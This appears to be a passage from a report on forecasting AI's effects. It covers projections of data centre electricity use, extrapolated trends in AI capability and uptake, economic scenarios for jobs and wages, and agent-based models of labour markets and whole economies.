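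Unlike the one in *Forbes*, that calculation can underestimate electricity use, because it assumes that the kind of task and the electricity used per task stay the same. Video generation and AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text answer. If 1% of queries became tasks that each use 1,000 times as much, total electricity use would rise about 11-fold with the same number of queries. Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

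Lovins (2025) still sees a risk of repeating the mistake of 1999. He argues that AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year, that nobody knows how many people will pay for AI, and that companies could waste more than $100 billion on unneeded data centres and power stations. Rising efficiency is a weak reason to expect flat demand, because in 2025 electricity use rose by 17% in all data centres and by 50% in those built mainly for AI, despite the huge gains per task. The uncertainty about paying customers is a better reason for caution, since developers now depend on borrowed money and investors could stop lending.

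### Forecasts built from chip shipments

The main official forecasts now start from the equipment that manufacturers expect to ship. The IEA uses expected server shipments over the next five years, including servers with accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It then has to assume how much power each server draws, how heavily it is used and how much electricity goes to cooling.

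Those assumptions matter even when the number of chips is certain. In the IEA's central case, companies add about 20 gigawatts (GW) of servers with accelerators in 2030. At maximum power all year, the servers alone would use 175 TWh. With a PUE of 1.2, they would use 105 TWh if they averaged half their maximum power and 147 TWh if they averaged 70%. In 1999, Koomey and colleagues found that electronic equipment typically drew only a third to a half of the power on its label.

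Shipments are nevertheless a good guide to the next few years, because supply limits how many chips companies can run, and a new chip factory takes about two years to start producing. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that, until 2027, makers of the fast memory that accelerators need can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year. Further ahead, the number of chips depends on demand for AI, which is as uncertain as the electricity forecast.

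The IEA's central projection of data centre electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported it as 945 TWh, and the 2026 update gives about 950. In the highest of the IEA's four 2025 cases, electricity use tripled from 2024 to 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. The agency now thinks shortages of memory, transformers and grid connections make such fast growth less likely before 2030, but growth could exceed its projections afterwards. Its other cases assume weaker demand for AI or better efficiency.

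Growth in 2025 matched the IEA's projection, but this is a weak test. The agency published the projection in April of that year, and the 2025 figure is also an IEA estimate. If the agency assumes that servers run closer to full capacity than they do, the same error enters both the projection and the estimate, and the two still match.

The IEA also expects growth in AI's electricity use to slow sharply. In its central case, AI-focused data centres use 465 TWh in 2030, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That is growth of about 25% a year, down from 50% in 2025. If use kept growing by 50% a year, it would exceed 1,100 TWh in 2030. For years the IEA wrongly assumed that growth in solar power would slow in a similar way, but for AI it has evidence of physical shortages for at least the next two years.

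Berkeley Lab gives a wider range for the United States alone. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates, also from expected equipment shipments, that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. The 2024 edition gave 6.7% to 12.0% for 2028. Because the new figures are for two years later, they are not necessarily a large upward revision. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) puts the current share at about 4.5%. Steady growth from there to 11.8% would pass through 7% to 8% in 2028, towards the lower end of the earlier range.

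### Announced projects and connection requests

Another way to forecast electricity use is to add up the data centres that companies have announced or the grid connections they have requested. In Texas, large electricity users were requesting 63 GW of connections in December 2024, 130 GW four months later and over 230 GW by January 2026. Record demand on the Texas grid is 85 GW. About three-quarters of the early requests came from data centres, and if that share has held, data centres now account for about 170 GW of the queue. In the IEA's central case, all the data centres in the world draw an average of 108 GW in 2030.

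The queue overstates future demand, partly because developers can apply in several places for a data centre they intend to build once. If a company applies to four utilities for one 500-megawatt site, it adds 2,000 megawatts to the queues. Developers also tend to request more power than a data centre needs at first. If the finished site draws 300 megawatts, the requests were nearly seven times its actual demand. Other projects fail for lack of money, equipment or local consent. In three months of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion.

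Forecasters can still use project lists if they discount them. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the electricity research institute EPRI, combines operating data centres, construction in progress and announced plans into low, medium and high scenarios. In these scenarios, data centres use 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030, close to the range Berkeley Lab estimated from shipments. EPRI's range is 60% higher than its previous one, so the agreement may not last. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated in late 2025 that American utilities' forecasts for data centres in 2030, about 90 GW in total, were roughly 25 GW too high.

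Forecasts have also been too low. BloombergNEF expected American data centres to have about 40 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, but they had 47 GW, according to Utility Dive. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* reports that the firm's forecast for 2035 rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December and 194 GW seven months later. Forecasts based on chips are not always lower than others. The firm's chip-based forecast for 2033 is 207 GW, which is 42 GW above its other forecast for that year. Even data centres' current share of American electricity is uncertain. BloombergNEF puts it at 5.9% and Berkeley Lab at about 4.5%.

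None of these methods represents the developers who file the requests. A developer who sees a longer queue has more reason to apply in several places, which lengthens the queue further, and a fitted curve would treat the result as growing demand. An agent-based model of developers could estimate how much of the Texas queue comes from this behaviour, and how a large deposit for each application would change it. To calibrate the model, a researcher would need to know which applications belong to the same project. Several grid operators have begun to demand larger upfront payments, and the number of requests then withdrawn will give the first evidence of how many were serious.

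## Extrapolated forecasts of AI capability, uptake and economic effect

Forecasts of AI's electricity use and of its effect on jobs both need an assumption about how much AI people will use. Forecasters often start from charts of how quickly the models are improving, but these show only what AI can do. The number of people and firms using it is a second series, and the effect on output and employment is a third. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it becomes.

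### What models can do

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering) that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. That line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for a line through the record-setting non-reasoning models.

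Epoch also published a range with a 90% chance of containing the next record. For 9 November 2026, the line gives 167.9 and the range runs from 164.4 to 173.9. On that day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the line. In late August, the best public model had been 2.5 points below the line, or two months behind. Records arrive in jumps, so how accurate such a forecast looks depends partly on when someone checks it.

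Older extrapolations of the index were too low. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had improved by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the older rate from the April 2024 record of 128 would have predicted 148 for November 2026, 26 points too low. For an early version of the index, which used different units, Epoch AI suggested extending the trend as a naive forecast. That trend was a yearly gain equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which is 12.4 points on the present scale. Extending it from GPT-5's score gives about 165 or 166 for November 2026.

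METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure of AI capability that, unlike an index point, has an everyday meaning. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually works on them for much less than two hours.

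Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up in 2024. Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The table extends the 50 minutes of February 2025 to November 2026.

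| Assumption | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 50 minutes |
| Doubling every seven months | 6.6 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 31 hours |
| Reported | About 40 hours |

Extrapolating the long-run trend since 2019 gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of six. Extrapolating the possible acceleration would have come much closer, but in early 2025 the evidence for it came from only a handful of models.

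Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, faced the same choice in January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours. The working week reported in November is at the upper end of Cotra's range.

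Steeper curves can predict too much progress. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at a stricter success rate of 80% (tdo, 2025). A reader replied that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, reached four hours by the end of that year. Even at the pace reported in late 2026, going from 25 minutes to four hours takes about a year.

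METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It rejects a logistic curve because an S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. The forecast also depends on being able to measure the horizon, which has become the harder problem. With the task set METR used until the autumn of 2026, readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and the uncertainty range around the 12-hour reading was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had made growth look faster than it was, because it inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less.

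METR then added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Measurement will get harder still as the horizon grows. A 40-hour horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the summer of 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if it doubles every seven months. To check either date in the same way, METR would have to pay people to spend a year on a single task, or rely on guesses of how long they would take.

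A long horizon on these tasks doesn't mean that AI can do a job. METR notes that its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. Its human testers also know no more about the project than a new employee would. Models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Epoch found a similar gap when it gave six models, including the two with the highest index scores, tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

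Both series mostly cover models that companies have released. METR's includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, while Epoch's data for the same months do not. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, or a government starts to require approval before release, a chart of public models will flatten even if progress continues. Outsiders may not be able to get the missing data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

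### Who uses AI, and what counts as use

Uptake follows capability only loosely. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) separate four layers: what AI can do, what commercial tools offer, what workers use and what they routinely hand over to AI. To measure routine delegation, they compared 888,000 public instruction files for AI agents with descriptions of the tasks in 748 American occupations. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, the better-paid ones matched the files more closely. Among those that require a master's degree or more, the better-paid ones matched less closely, and technical capability did not explain why. The people who publish such files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, so the pattern may change as adoption spreads.

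The level of uptake depends on how it is defined. The American figures below come from the household survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming; the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, as cited in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026); and the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on the forecasting website Metaculus.

| What counts as use | Share | Date |
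|---|---|---|
| People aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | About 55% | August 2025 |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees | 32% | Late 2025 |
| Firms whose workers use generative AI in their own tasks | 23% | Late 2025 |
| Firms that use AI, each counted once | 18% | Late 2025 |
| Workers who use AI daily | 15% | May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI | 1.4% | Mid-2026 |

The last row gives the starting point of Korinek and colleagues' economic model. They estimate that AI has reached 14% of tasks, weighted by time, and assume that people use it in a tenth of the cases where they could. A forecaster could therefore place the same country more than halfway up its adoption curve or near the bottom, depending on the measure.

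A change of definition can also look like growth. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about one in ten said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share rose to around 18%. Someone who fitted a curve across the change would have mistaken the new question for a surge in adoption.

Company user counts provide a longer series for a single product. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Extending this growth to late February 2026 gives about 1.2 billion with an exponential curve and 1.05 billion with a straight line, but OpenAI reported 900 million. The usual extrapolations of capability were too low over the same period, so a forecaster who used the models' improvement as a guide to user numbers would have made a larger error.

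AI use can grow much faster than the number of users. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. It counts tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure text. Between January and September 2026, the monthly total rose 16-fold. Tokens from responses in which the model called on other software, which the paper treats as agents' work, rose 41-fold, while the rest rose fivefold. An agent request uses about 48,000 tokens on average, compared with 9,500 for a request that involves neither agents nor coding. One person who switches from asking questions to running an agent can therefore raise the total as much as several new users.

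The same records show how much a forecast depends on its assumed ceiling. If a forecaster in April 2026 fitted two logistic curves to the agents' share of tokens over the previous six months, one with a ceiling of 60% and the other with a ceiling of 100%, both would match the data to within about two percentage points on average.

| Month | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 100% | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
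| March 2026 | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| June 2026 | 59% | 82% | 64% |
| September 2026 | 60% | 95% | 77% |

By June the actual share had passed the lower ceiling but was well below the higher curve. The forecasts differ far more for a quantity with no natural limit, such as monthly token use. Logistic curves with ceilings of 2,000 trillion and 50,000 trillion tokens a month both match OpenRouter's totals for January to September 2026 to within about 6% on average, but they forecast 1,900 trillion and 18,700 trillion for September 2027.

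### A model of the economy with three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues do not extend a curve of economic growth. They use a structural model, a set of equations that describe how firms divide work between people and machines and how wages and employment respond. In the model, the economy's output comes from a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. AI takes over or assists with some of them, and the model has four main inputs for this:

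- m is the share of tasks that AI can affect.
- d is the share of cases in which people use it for those tasks.
- a is the productivity gain in each such case, in logarithms, so that 0.45 means 57% more output for the same work.
- ψ is the share of AI use that replaces the worker instead of assisting one.

Multiplying the first three by labour's 60% share of income nearly reproduces the model's gain in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital:

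productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

In the middle scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 3.2%, and the full model gives 3.1%. GDP rises by more because higher returns attract investment in extra machines and computers, which add to output.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of workers, and AI affects only the tasks in these occupations. When demand for cognitive workers falls, their wages fall slowly, so firms also cut jobs. Displaced workers look for work mainly in the other group, where wages rise, but changing occupation takes time, so unemployment rises. The table shows the inputs and results for the start of 2030.

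| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use where possible (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per case | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
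| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the model, the economy without AI grows 2% a year and unemployment is 3.8%. The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions, much as the IEA does with its energy scenarios. They argue that because the inputs are measurable, data over the next few years will show which path the economy is on.

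That may take longer than the argument implies, because the model's inputs follow logistic curves. Korinek and colleagues start d at 10% in mid-2026 in all three scenarios, choose a different value for 2030 in each, and connect the two with a logistic curve whose ceiling is 100%. By mid-2027 the curves reach about 12%, 16% and 19%. These small gaps are hard to detect when the 10% is a rough judgement, and the scenarios' results diverge mostly after 2027. Korinek told Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two would show how quickly capability and use are spreading.

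The economic assumptions matter as much as those about AI, so even a perfect forecast of capability and uptake would leave a wide range of outcomes for workers. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages close half the gap to their new market level each year. If wages adjust at once instead, unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6%, but their wages are 42% lower than without AI. If wages close a tenth of the gap each year, they end up 3% higher than without AI, but unemployment reaches 24%. The average wage in the same scenario ranges from 9% lower to 30% higher, depending on how readily investors supply more capital.

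The model also leaves out much that could change the result, including advances in robotics and recessions, in which job losses reduce spending and cause further job losses. Faster research adds very little, because physical tasks hold it back. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in the extreme scenario than without AI, which the economists say is probably too low. Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the online tool in which readers can change the inputs, describes that scenario as probably the result of AI systems that improve themselves. The model can include such self-improvement only through the values the user chooses for m, d and a.

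Anthropic sells AI, so its researchers have an interest in how people see AI's economic effects, but views within the company differ. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in June 2026 that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. In July Peter McCrory, a co-author of the scenarios, reviewed 18 months of the company's research and saw no significant effect on the American labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. This fits the modest scenario but would also fit the early years of the others. The modest scenario adds 0.1 percentage points to unemployment in 2030, which would be too little to see in a monthly survey.

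### Forecasts based on judgement

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults their questions in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents disagreed widely, and about 30% expected AI to save no time even on suitable tasks. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions used in the model, and those who answered "not sure" may have had different expectations from those who did.

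Metaculus combines the forecasts of many volunteers, who revise them as news arrives. They expect total American employment to fall by 2035 while median wages grow, the working week to shorten by about two hours and unemployment among new graduates to nearly double from its 2025 level. One forecaster expects employment to be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. The forecaster reached the 2027 figure by extrapolating the past trend in employment and lowering it slightly. For later years the forecaster is extremely uncertain, mainly about policy and how fast workers adjust. By comparison, the extreme scenario's 11.9% unemployment would mean about 8% fewer people in work than unemployment of 3.8%.

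Ezra Karger and colleagues took a similar approach in *Forecasting the economic effects of AI* (March 2026), surveying academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasts and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected economic growth of about 2.5% a year, close to the modest scenario, despite expecting large advances in AI. The economists disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so better extrapolations of capability would settle only a small part of their disagreement.

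### Job postings after a release of AI agents

Borri and colleagues provide early evidence for checking these forecasts. They matched the OpenRouter records with 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 publicly traded American companies. They estimated each company's exposure to AI agents by measuring how closely its share price had moved with weekly growth in agents' token use, after allowing for market-wide movements. They then compared companies before and after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a tool that greatly expanded what agents could do.

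Before the release, a company's exposure was not significantly related to growth in its job postings. In the six months after it, postings grew 4.7% less at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The difference was 4.5% for positions below senior level, and the researchers found no significant effect for senior positions. Advertised wages did not fall.

The result supports Metaculus forecasters' concern about new graduates. The steady wages are consistent with Korinek and colleagues' assumption that wages adjust slowly and some of the effect falls on employment instead, although nine months is too short to test that assumption properly. But the study compares companies with one another, so it does not show how many jobs the whole economy has lost. If people an exposed company would have hired find work at a less exposed one, total employment does not change.

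For the same reason, some workers can suffer a serious loss while the total holds steady. Suppose junior jobs at exposed companies make up 5% of all postings and fall by a fifth. Total postings then fall by only 1%, which ordinary growth in construction or health care could offset, while many new graduates find it much harder to get a first job. So McCrory's finding of no significant effect overall and the finding of Borri and colleagues can both be right.

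Predicting job losses from AI use can be misleading. Between March and June 2026, the sixth and ninth months after the release, agents' use of tokens on OpenRouter tripled, but the estimated effect on postings barely changed, going from 4.7% to 4.3%. A forecast that made job losses proportional to use would have predicted far larger losses in June.

There are also reasons to doubt the measure of exposure. Agents' token use is erratic, with weekly growth that typically varies by 36 percentage points, and a share price may move with it by coincidence. In the longer-running comparison, which does not depend on the release date, the largest effect was in health care, which is surprising because the technology was then used mainly for coding. But the researchers also found that companies with higher exposure were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings, which suggests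 that the measure captures something real.

### The case for extrapolation

The strongest results for extrapolation come from the capability series. A straight line through the scores of the six reasoning models that set records on the Epoch index up to GPT-5 in August 2025 gives 162.0 when extended to June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the record-setting model released that month, scored 162.5. A forecast of no change would have been 12.5 points too low. The hindcast uses Epoch's present estimates of the older scores, which may differ slightly from those available in 2025, and it starts after the change of pace that the older trend missed. Even so, an error of half a point ten months ahead is hard for a more elaborate method to beat.

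One reason may be that the total combines the work of many companies and research methods. When one laboratory stalls, another often sets the next record, so the series is smoother than any one company's progress. An agent-based model of the laboratories would need data on their budgets, chips and unpublished research, which they mostly keep secret.

Another advantage of extrapolation is that anyone can check its forecasts. Epoch published its trend line with dates and ranges, so readers could test it against Claude Fable 5.2 within weeks. Cotra could recognise an error less than two months after making the forecast. The economic scenarios for 2030 are much harder to score, and they would still require a forecast of capability and uptake.

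Trends in AI capability cannot yet be used to forecast the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect. Korinek and colleagues took their 2030 values for this share from ratings of which tasks AI could feasibly help with, not from the Epoch index or METR's horizons. Neither measure has a tested conversion into a share of tasks, so for now a forecaster could extend both trends accurately and still have to guess whether AI could affect 20% or 50% of the economy's work.

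## Agent-based simulations of AI's effect on work

Korinek and colleagues' economic scenarios divide workers into two groups, so they cannot show whether a laid-off dispatcher will find work as easily as a laid-off accountant. An agent-based model can follow each worker separately. These models have no track record yet in forecasting AI's effect on work, but economists have tested agent-based models of whole economies against standard forecasting methods.

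### Forecasting a whole economy

*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review of the field, traces these models back to Bergmann's 1974 model of the United States. It names a model of Austria, published by Poledna, Miess and colleagues in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), as the most influential so far. The Austrian model has one agent for every person and business, or 8.8 million people and more than half a million firms in 62 industries. In each simulated quarter, firms forecast growth and inflation and decide how much to produce, hire, borrow and spend on supplies, while households spend their income. If a firm goes bankrupt, its workers and suppliers lose income, which can bankrupt other firms.

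To reduce the risk of overfitting, Poledna and colleagues took most of the model's parameters directly from official statistics, including census data, tax revenues and input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other.

They started the model from each of 39 quarters between early 2010 and late 2019, ran it 500 times from each starting point and compared the average with what happened up to three years later. Four standard models made forecasts for the same period. The simplest predicts a variable's growth from its growth in the previous quarter. A vector autoregression does this for eight series at once and lets each influence the others, and an error-correction model adds long-run relationships between the series. The fourth is the type that central banks use, in which households and firms plan ahead rationally. The table gives the root mean squared error for GDP,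 a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large ones.

| Model | One quarter ahead | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable trend | 0.52% | 1.26% | 2.12% | 2.89% |
| Vector autoregression | 0.45% | 1.78% | 4.06% | 5.83% |
| Error-correction model | 0.40% | 0.77% | 1.34% | 2.06% |
| Central-bank model | 0.51% | 1.36% | 2.16% | 2.78% |
| Agent-based model | 0.51% | 1.33% | 2.19% | 2.97% |

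The agent-based model was about as accurate on GDP as the one-variable trend and the central-bank model, and the differences were not statistically significant. Poledna and colleagues conclude that it can compete with standard models, which nobody had shown before. But the error-correction model, which does not simulate people or firms, had the lowest error at every horizon, about 30% below the agent-based model's after three years. The 39 forecasts overlap heavily, so even large differences could be due to chance.

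The simulation probably performed about as well as the one-variable trend partly because its agents use a similar trend. Every simulated firm predicts the economy's output from its previous level and updates the prediction rule each quarter, and these expectations drive most of the model's growth over two to three years. The simulation adds shocks, bankruptcies and shortages, which were modest in Austria in the 2010s.

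The test was also easier than real forecasting because the researchers used revised statistics, and Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late. They acknowledge that data available at the time would have been better.

Unlike a forecast of total GDP, the simulation's forecast can be broken down by industry, but the industry figures were not always accurate. Its three-year error was about 10% smaller than a vector autoregression's in construction, but 3.7 times as large in real estate and 65% larger in information and communication. That last sector includes software firms, for which a forecaster of AI's effects would particularly want accurate figures.

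Knowing about outside events mattered more than the choice of model. When Poledna and colleagues gave the models the actual path of Austria's exports, imports and government spending, the agent-based model's three-year error fell from 2.97% to 1.26%. The error fell to 1.44% for the one-variable trend and to 1.11% for the error-correction model. For AI, the equivalent information would be how quickly firms adopt it, which nobody knows in advance.

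A model's good score can also depend on which years are counted. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) used only about 2,000 agents and one year's input-output table to forecast the next year's growth. For Austria, its average error was 0.42 percentage points in the five years between 2011 and 2019 that Jaraiz classes as normal, against 0.78 for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Over all nine years, its error was 1.22 points and the IMF's was 0.79. Predicting 2% growth every year would have given an average error of about 0.8 points.

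The same model's forecasts for Germany were too high in every year, by 3.7 percentage points on average, while a constant forecast of 2% would have missed by about one point. Jaraiz blames the model's assumption that exports will stay strong. Nobody can identify the normal years beforehand, and a year in which AI displaced many workers would not be normal.

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) reports that a later model made smaller errors than the Austrian one in a test on 38 countries, although neither predicted Austrian investment well between 2015 and 2018. In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna argue that agent-based models should be most useful in a crisis. Standard models usually assume the economy stays near a steady state, which removes the feedback that makes a crisis grow. Rapid job losses would create such feedback,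 because people who lose their income spend less.

### Workers moving between occupations

*Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) models who loses from automation. It represents the United States labour market as a network of 464 occupations. The strength of each link depends on how often people who changed jobs moved from one occupation to the other in survey records from 2010 to 2017.

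In each time step, some workers lose their jobs and some vacancies open. Part of this is random, but more jobs end in occupations that have more workers than employers want, and more vacancies open in those that have fewer. Every unemployed worker then applies for one vacancy. The chance that a worker from occupation i applies for a job in occupation j is:

chance = (V_j × A_ij) / (the sum of V_k × A_ik over all occupations k)

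V_j is the number of vacancies in occupation j, and A_ij is the share of job changers from occupation i who move there. Suppose 60% of dispatchers who change jobs become dispatchers elsewhere, 30% become drivers and 10% become clerks. If there are 10 vacancies for dispatchers, 40 for drivers and 20 for clerks, multiplying each share by the matching number of vacancies gives 6, 12 and 2, which add up to 20. A laid-off dispatcher therefore has a 60% chance of applying for a driving job, a 30% chance of applying for another dispatching job and a 10% chance of applying for a clerk's job. Employers pick one applicant at random for each vacancy, and a vacancy with no applicants stays open.

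To simulate automation, the researchers changed how many workers employers want in each occupation. They used Frey and Osborne's estimates of the probability that computers could do each job, and treated a probability of 70% as a loss of 70% of the jobs in that occupation. Frey and Osborne had estimated technical feasibility, not the share of jobs that firms would cut, so the size of the shock is an assumption. Demand changes along an S-curve, mostly within about ten years. The total number of jobs stays the same because the researchers assumed that working hours would fall in the remaining jobs and employers would hire more people to do them.

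The researchers ran the same shock on an imaginary labour market in which any worker can move equally easily to any occupation.

| | Observed links between occupations | Workers can move anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before the shock | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment at its peak | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before the shock | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Long-term unemployment at its peak | 2.6% | About 1.0% |

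With the observed links, unemployment rises by 1.4 percentage points even though the economy loses no jobs overall, because many vacancies open in occupations that displaced workers rarely enter. Unemployment later falls to 5.1%, slightly below its starting level.

Outcomes differ much more between occupations than the national rate suggests. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides face the same estimated risk of automation, about 72%. During the shock, long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks without work) rises by 21% among dispatchers but falls by 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. Long-term unemployment also rises among childcare workers and electricians, despite their low risk of automation, because people displaced from other jobs compete with them. Neither effect would be visible in a ranking of occupations by risk.

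The result also depends heavily on which estimate of automation the modeller uses. When the researchers replaced Frey and Osborne's figures with scores by Brynjolfsson and colleagues for how suitable each occupation is for machine learning, total unemployment hardly changed. Those scores are similar across most occupations, so fewer workers have to move. Forecasters can't use the network to determine which set of estimates is right.

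The researchers calibrated the model to the US Beveridge curve, the relationship between vacancies and unemployment, from December 2007 to December 2018. They mainly adjusted the rates at which jobs end and vacancies open, and imposed an artificial business cycle. The model reproduced the curve, including the higher unemployment in the recovery than in the recession at the same level of vacancies. But the match is to national totals during a recession and recovery, so it does not show whether the model correctly predicts what happens to dispatchers when software takes over their work.

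The researchers did not compare any of the model's forecasts with later data. A second method of calibration changed the exact numbers but not the general pattern across occupations. The researchers write that accurate prediction would require better calibration and adding wages to the model. If crowding pushed down childcare workers' pay, for example, employers might hire more of them, and the harm would appear as low wages instead of unemployment.

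For a country as large as the United States, equations that track employment, unemployment and vacancies in each of the 464 occupations gave almost the same results as simulating every worker. The model's advantage over a national average therefore comes from the links between occupations.

### Exposure to AI and the loss of jobs

The Iceberg Index, which Ayush Chopra and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2025, uses a database that describes 151 million American workers by occupation, location and skills, and matches more than 32,000 skills with what thousands of AI tools can do. The index is the share of wages that employers pay for skills AI tools can perform. If AI could perform skills that account for a fifth of a bookkeeper's pay, that fifth would count towards the index.

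For the whole country, the index is 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion in wages. Computing and technology jobs, where AI use is already visible, account for 2.2 percentage points of this, or about $211 billion. Most of the rest is in administration, finance and professional services, and is spread across all the states.

The researchers state that the index measures technical exposure and does not predict job losses or when firms will adopt AI, but some news reports presented 11.7% as the share of the workforce that AI could already replace. The figure would be the same whether AI could do about an eighth of everyone's work or all the work of about an eighth of equally paid workers, but the effects on employment would be very different. Use is also much lower than exposure. If people used AI in a tenth of the cases where they could, as Korinek and colleagues assume for 2026, AI would be doing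 work worth about 1.2% of wages.

The simulation behind the index represents each of the 151 million workers as an agent. The researchers call it a large population model and designed it to let states test policies before paying for them. But the 11.7% figure does not depend on any worker's behaviour. Anyone with the same tables of skills, wages and AI tools could calculate it without running the simulation, so the figure's accuracy is no evidence that the simulated workers behave realistically.

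GDP, income and unemployment explain less than 5% of the variation in the index between states. The index may therefore capture a risk that ordinary statistics miss, or it may have little to do with economic outcomes. Only later data on jobs and wages can show which is true.

*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) tested several older exposure scores against monthly records from state unemployment insurance offices, broken down by occupation, from 2010 to 2020. Individual scores predicted unemployment poorly, but a combination of them did much better. This supports combining forecasts, though the period ended before generative AI came into wide use.

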